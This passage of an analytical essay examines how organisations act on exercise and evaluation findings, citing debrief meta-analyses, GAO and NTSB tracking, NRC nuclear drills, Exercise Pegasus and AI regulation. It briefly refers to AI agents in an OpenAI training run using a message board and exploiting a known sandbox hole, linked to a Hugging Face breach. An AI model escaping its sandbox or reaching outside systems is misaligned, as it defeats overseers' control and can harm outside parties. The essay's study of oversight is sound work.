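No direct evidence shows that fear of embarrassment held back the May or June warnings. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public the day after. It was less open about the details at first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days after the announcement, while the company said it was still investigating. An employee in May may have worried about delaying a colleague's project, but only internal messages or testimony could show that.

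OpenAI used the evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needed, and the alert of 19 July led staff to stop a run within hours, so the evaluations were not rituals either. The decision of 27 June is closer to what Vaughan described at NASA, where engineers grew used to damage that had not yet caused a disaster. The agents had been using the message board for weeks without any known harm to outsiders, and the on-call staff may have taken that as a reason not to worry. In that case, naming an owner would have helped only if the owner had judged the danger differently.

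## What gets findings fixed?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who may stop a run, and it later used its own agents to retest its repairs. Emergency planners have recommended similar remedies for years. The main ones are to give each finding an owner with a deadline and funding; have an outsider track the finding; publish it; test people without warning; and retest the weakness before closing the finding.

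There is little evidence for these remedies. No trial seems to have tested whether any of them leads organisations to fix more exercise findings. The strongest research in the area is on debriefs, and it measures how well people perform, not whether organisations fix findings.

### What debriefs improve

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples, with 2,136 participants in total, from studies that compared performance with and without a debrief. On average, debriefs raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical team that debriefs would do better than about 75% of teams that don't. The effect was similar for teams and individuals, and for simulated and real work.

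Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur found a slightly larger effect in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (2021). Across 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, the average gain was 0.79 standard deviations. That would put the typical debriefed team ahead of about 79% of teams that weren't debriefed.

These are large gains for something as simple as a meeting, but they are gains in how well people do a task after discussing it. In the flood example, a duty officer who has been through a debrief may phone the absent official sooner next time. He still can't approve the warning himself, because the debrief has not changed the rule. If he moves to another job, the city loses that improvement.

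Research on exercises has a similar limit. Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed studies of health exercises in *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017). They found that participants commonly reported knowing the plans better and feeling more confident, but there was little evidence on whether their organisations later responded better to a real emergency. A hospital could therefore prepare its staff better through excellent exercises and debriefs without fixing any of the faults that need a new rule, a new contract or more money.

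### An owner with a deadline and money

Naming an owner addresses findings that everyone agrees with but no one acts on. Most of the evidence comes from cases where findings had no owner, such as the British readiness board and the Hurricane Pam workshops. Those cases show that findings stall without an owner or money, but they don't show how many would have been acted on with both.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* proposes that the government publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six. The plan would list specific steps and the body responsible for each. It would not have to name a person or a budget, so a department could be made responsible for a step without having anyone free to do it.

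The inquiry and the government disagree about who should be responsible for the largest risks. At present, a designated department prepares for each risk and leads the response to it. The inquiry wanted the Cabinet Office to take over both roles for emergencies that affect the whole country. In its response to the inquiry's first report, the UK Government (2025) kept the lead departments, arguing that they best understand each risk and have the relationships needed to deal with it. But it gave the Cabinet Office a greater role in preparing for catastrophic risks.

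The government's argument is reasonable, since the Cabinet Office would struggle to run hospital planning from the centre. But each body may leave a difficult finding to the other. The new arrangements do include a single committee of ministers, with the health secretary as a standing member, and a board of senior officials that meets monthly. That would be a clear improvement on the readiness board, provided the members can assign people and money.

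Even a well-funded owner can meet a deadline without fixing anything, as with FEMA's model seminar for Central City. A deadline for "warnings go out within 20 minutes while the official is away" would be harder to meet with paperwork alone than a deadline for "review approval arrangements".

### Tracking by an outsider

Someone responsible for fixing a finding may find it easy to let the deadline pass if she reports only to her manager. An outsider who keeps the list of findings can ask about the fix every few months and has less reason to accept a weak excuse.

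GAO, which reviewed the US Navy's fire reforms, for example, cannot make an agency follow its advice, but it checks each recommendation for years afterwards and decides for itself whether the agency has carried it out. In recent years it has usually reported that agencies carried out 70% to 77% of its recommendations within four years.

British public inquiries seem to do much worse. *Why we've launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*, by the campaign group Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK, says that about 30 inquiries into healthcare scandals made more than 1,400 recommendations over three decades, and that public bodies fully implemented only one in five.

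Tracking does not explain the whole difference. GAO often asks one agency for one narrow change, while an inquiry may ask a government to reorganise itself. The lower figure also counts only full implementation, and the group has an interest in showing that governments ignore inquiries. Still, GAO continues to operate after it publishes a report, whereas an inquiry normally closes and leaves follow-up to others.

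Britain now has several trackers for the Covid inquiry. The Cabinet Office started an online dashboard in November 2025 and redesigned it a year later, according to its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025). The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) goes through the inquiry's first recommendations one by one. Both are useful to readers, but in each case a government is assessing its own work, and the Cabinet Office is responsible for many of the actions on its dashboard.

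The campaigners' tracker is independent. In September 2026 the campaigners rated 11 of the inquiry's first 36 recommendations as on track, 13 as making moderate progress and 6 as making little progress. The government had rejected the other 6. But as volunteers, the campaigners can't demand to inspect a ministry's stockpile. The inquiry recommended a permanent independent body to assess how prepared the whole country is. That body would be closer to GAO's position if it also had the right to see the evidence.

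### Publication

Publishing a finding puts it in front of people who may need it, as councils needed the results of Exercise Alice. It also makes inaction more embarrassing. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (2003), a study of Wisconsin hospitals by Judith Hibbard, Jean Stockard and Martin Tusler, provides some experimental support for this second effect. Some hospitals had their results published, and the researchers randomly assigned the others to receive a private report or no report. Hospitals with published results put more effort into improvement, especially in areas where they had scored badly.

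The design was good, but the hospitals with public reports were all in one part of the state, and the researchers had not chosen them at random. Hospitals also compete for patients, so a bad public score could cost them money. A city's emergency planning office has no customers to lose, so publication might have less effect on it.

Publication can also make the findings worse, because evaluators may soften what they know reporters will read. Publishing the findings and the action plan but keeping the debrief private could avoid this. The inquiry's recommendation would allow it, since it calls for a summary of the findings, not a transcript.

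### Tests without warning

Unannounced tests are meant to stop people from preparing for the test instead of the emergency. The US Navy had a better fire record after it began surprise inspections, but it made many other changes at the same time.

A better-controlled study, *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Lars Ehlers and colleagues, 2017), was less encouraging. In this randomised trial, inspectors visited some Danish hospitals by surprise and gave others notice. The surprise visits were no better at finding problems.

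The two results may not conflict. A hospital can't easily rewrite its procedures or rebuild a ward in the weeks before a visit, so advance notice may not help it much. A ship's crew, however, can rehearse a fire drill on the morning of an inspection. Surprise is likely to matter most when the weakness is in what people do under pressure, and least when it is in a document or a building. In the flood example, an unannounced exercise would show whether the official answers her phone, but anyone could find the gap in the approval rule by reading it.

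The inquiry also recommends that governments use red teams from outside the civil service to challenge plans and the evidence behind them. Such a team might have asked why the Cygnus scenario skipped the first six weeks. But red teams only find weaknesses, and without the other remedies those weaknesses may go unfixed for years, as they did at the FAA.

### How nuclear plants retest

American nuclear power plants use most of these remedies at once. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required each plant to hold a large emergency exercise, normally every two years. NRC inspectors watch and grade the plant's staff, while FEMA does the same for the state and local authorities nearby.

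Under the NRC's rules as they stood in 2025, the plant first critiques its own performance. Inspectors make their own list of weaknesses and compare it with the plant's. If the plant found a weakness and corrects it, the weakness usually counts little against the plant. If the inspectors saw something serious that the plant's critique missed, the NRC can issue a formal finding. A manager therefore takes a bigger risk by hiding a poor performance than by reporting it, whereas in many organisations reporting it is riskier.

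The rules also require a plant to correct any weakness that its critique identifies. If an exercise goes so badly that the NRC can't conclude the plant would protect the public, the plant must hold a remedial exercise. When FEMA gives a local authority its most serious grade, the authority normally has 120 days to fix the fault and demonstrate the fix. If serious gaps in a plant's emergency preparedness remain four months after the NRC identifies them, the commission must consider shutting the reactor down.

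Between exercises, the NRC tracks how often, over the previous two years, a plant's staff classified an emergency correctly, notified the authorities in time and recommended the right protection for the public. If the rate falls below 90%, the NRC inspects the plant more closely.

This is probably the most complete system for acting on exercise results, but it is hard to prove that it works. Every American plant has to take part, so there are no plants without the system to compare them with. The United States has not had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, but safer reactors may explain that better than good exercises do. The running score also comes largely from drills that the plants grade themselves.

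In 2011 the NRC required more varied exercise scenarios, partly because the old ones had become predictable. They tended to build up to a large release of radiation, so experienced staff could guess what was coming. Good scores may have partly reflected how well staff knew the pattern.

A retest can also be too similar to the original, so that people pass without fixing the underlying problem. If a city trains one deputy to approve warnings and retests with that deputy on duty, it will pass, but the next flood may come when both the deputy and the usual approver are away. The retest should keep the usual approver absent but change the circumstances of that absence.

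### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, in autumn 2025, gave Britain a chance to show whether it now handles exercise findings differently. It was the country's largest pandemic simulation to date. The health department led it with the UK Health Security Agency, which has taken over much of Public Health England's work. According to the UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), every government department took part, along with the devolved governments and local resilience forums.

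The scenario dealt with some of the gaps left by earlier exercises. In it, a new enterovirus spread from a fictional island. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can cause meningitis or paralysis. The three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the virus's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the harm.

However, the exercise probably revealed little about exhaustion. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*, a peer pointed out that a real pandemic has no breaks of several weeks in which officials can rest. The minister replied that the organisers had used focus groups and other methods to make the exercise as realistic as possible. About 6,000 professionals took part in each phase, so running it continuously for three months would have been very expensive.

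NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* says the exercise's objectives include reporting on "relevant areas of learning". By September 2025 the government had committed to communicating the findings as the inquiry recommended, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). The UK Government had agreed to publish findings only from its largest, "Tier 1" exercises, which include Pegasus. Its guidance recommends a report within three months and an action plan within six, but the government warned that a public report on a Tier 1 exercise might take up to 12 months.

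Whether the report is late depends on when the exercise ended. Live play finished on 5 November 2025, but the government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for the summer of 2026. The second row of this table is based on the assumption that the fourth phase finished on 31 August.

| Exercise counted as ending on | Inquiry's deadline for a report | Inquiry's deadline for an action plan | Government's 12-month limit |
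|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 5 November 2026 |
| 31 August 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 28 February 2027 | 31 August 2027 |

The full report does not appear to have come out by late November 2026. The UK Government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) web page gives the report's date as winter 2026. If the deadlines run from the end of live play, the government has missed both the inquiry's and its own, but if they run from the end of the recovery phase, the report may still be on time. Reporting on each phase separately would be sensible, because a fault in the containment phase remains just as urgent while officials prepare to rehearse recovery.

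The government published a new pandemic strategy on 25 March 2026, 140 days after live play ended, without waiting for the full report. It says early findings from Pegasus informed the strategy, which replaced the outdated 2011 flu plan. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* also promises about £1 billion for health protection, so some of the work has funding.

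It is much harder to tell whether each finding has an owner. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) groups its actions into three periods: up to March 2027, 2027 to 2028, and 2028 to 2030. The timeline generally does not list who will carry out each action. Some of the work does have a named owner, such as the new testing and contact tracing services, which the UK Health Security Agency will build. Without the full report, nobody outside government can check which findings the strategy addresses.

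Some entries are also easy to complete without changing much. One is to "explore" how to get funding to social care providers in a pandemic. Another is to write a pandemic action plan for adult social care in 2027 or 2028. In October 2016, Exercise Cygnus exposed the shortage of social care capacity, so the plan will arrive at least ten years later. A plan for discharging patients safely from hospital should come sooner, by March 2027.

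Funding for local services is another weak point. A vice-president of the Local Government Association told the Lords that local resilience forums were clearer about their roles after Pegasus but couldn't afford to keep the staff trained through the exercise. The minister mentioned £460 million for health and a pilot scheme for the forums, and hoped that any further funding issues would be dealt with later. If the trained staff leave before the next pandemic exercise, the forums will lose the benefit of Pegasus.

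The report itself will be the next useful evidence. Readers should be able to check each finding for a named body, a date and a plan to test the fix. The strategy is due for review in 2028, which would be a natural time to publish the results of those tests.

### Does tracking only produce closed tickets?

One objection is that organisations improve whatever outsiders count. If a minister asks each month how many findings are still open, officials will close findings, whether by repairing the fault, rewording the finding, merging it with another or declaring that a meeting has dealt with it. The Department of Energy site that closed a finding without fixing all of it had a tracking system, and so did the Navy when the Bonhomme Richard burned.

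The objection is a good reason not to let owners close their own findings. At the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, the recipient of a recommendation reports what it has done, but the board decides whether that was enough. The board can label a recommendation "Closed—Unacceptable Action", which ends the correspondence without recording the problem as fixed.

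Checking a random sample of closures takes less work than checking them all. Suppose a health agency has 100 findings and has closed 80. An outsider tests 20 of the 80 and finds that 5 of the weaknesses remain. If the sample is typical, a quarter of the closures are false and the agency has made about 60 real repairs. With only 20 checks, the true share of false closures could be from about 9% to 49%. This rough estimate is still more informative than the count of 80 closures, and officials who know that an outsider may test any closure have less reason to fake one.

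Abandoning the list would not help much either, since even a misleading list gives an auditor something to check.

### Should organisations carry out every recommendation?

Some recommendations are wrong, and others cost more than they are worth. If the phones fail in an exercise, evaluators might propose a satellite phone for every official in the city, when ten phones for the people who approve and send warnings might give nearly all the benefit. An organisation that aimed to carry out every recommendation would buy phones for all the officials, and its evaluators would learn to recommend only what it was sure to do.

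The aim should therefore be to fix findings rather than to implement every recommendation, since a recommendation is only one possible remedy. The inquiry found that nobody was properly in charge of preparing for whole-country emergencies, and it recommended abolishing the lead-department system. The government declined and offered a stronger Cabinet Office instead. If that works, the finding is fixed, but if it doesn't, the finding is still open, however good the reasons for rejecting the recommendation.

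The share of recommendations on track in the campaigners' tracker also depends on how the 6 rejected ones are counted. It is 11 of 36 (31%) if they count as failures and 11 of 30 (37%) if they are left out. Neither figure shows whether the government was right to reject them.

"Not worth the cost" can become an excuse, because the body that rejects a recommendation is often the one that would have to pay for it. The inquiry recommended that each government report to its legislature at least every three years on which recommendations it has accepted or rejected, with an analysis of the costs of acting and of accepting the risk. The National Transportation Safety Board also allows for disagreement. If a recipient persuades the board that a recommendation was mistaken, the board marks it "Closed—Reconsidered", which separates it from recommendations that were carried out or refused.

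A better target would be a decision on every serious finding, made by someone who must give reasons, in public where possible. Repairs would also have to pass a retest for any findings the organisation decides to fix.

### What AI rules require after a bad test

Rules for AI developers are usually more detailed about testing than about what must happen afterward. The European Union's AI Act goes further than most. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by attacking them, and must reduce the "systemic" risks they find, those large enough to affect the whole European market or society. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model.

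The code of practice that accompanies the act comes closest to requiring a retest. Under its safety chapter, published in July 2025, a developer that judges a model's risks unacceptable must take measures such as adding safeguards or holding back the release, then repeat its risk assessment before going ahead. This is the same sequence as a nuclear plant's remedial exercise, except that the developer assesses itself. The code is voluntary, though companies that don't sign it still have to comply with the act. Neither the code nor the act would do much about a fault too small to count as a systemic risk.

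A 2025 California law takes a different approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for not following it. If a developer promises in its framework to fix faults, the state can enforce that promise. But a developer that promises little can comply easily, so the law also gives developers some reason to keep their promises modest.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before continuing training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In principle the requirement would force repairs, since a known hole in a sandbox would undermine any argument that the sandbox was safe. It would also apply before release, during training, when the warnings of May and July 2026 arose.

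Other industries have used safety cases for decades, with mixed results. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report on his investigation, found that the aircraft's safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and roughly another 30% unclassified. People involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI safety case could fail the same way if the developer both writes and approves it, especially while an expensive training run sits idle.

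Another proposal is to embed outside evaluators within AI companies. They could read incident records as they appear, notice that two teams had seen the same message board, and ask in July what had happened to the finding from May. OpenAI's programme with METR, Apollo Research and others is a step in this direction, though OpenAI can withhold some material. Embedded evaluators could track findings well, but they could still be ignored, as the FAA's red team was, unless someone had a duty to answer them. Giving them the right to publish a list of unanswered findings would help. They may also grow friendly with the engineers they sit beside, and rotating them every year or so would reduce that risk.

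Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. Their effect will depend on what the auditors check. An auditor who compares a developer's records with its written procedures can confirm that the developer ran its tests and filed its reports, but could still give a clean result to a developer that fixed nothing. An auditor could learn far more by choosing 20 findings that the developer has closed and rerunning the original attacks, with small changes, on the model now in use.
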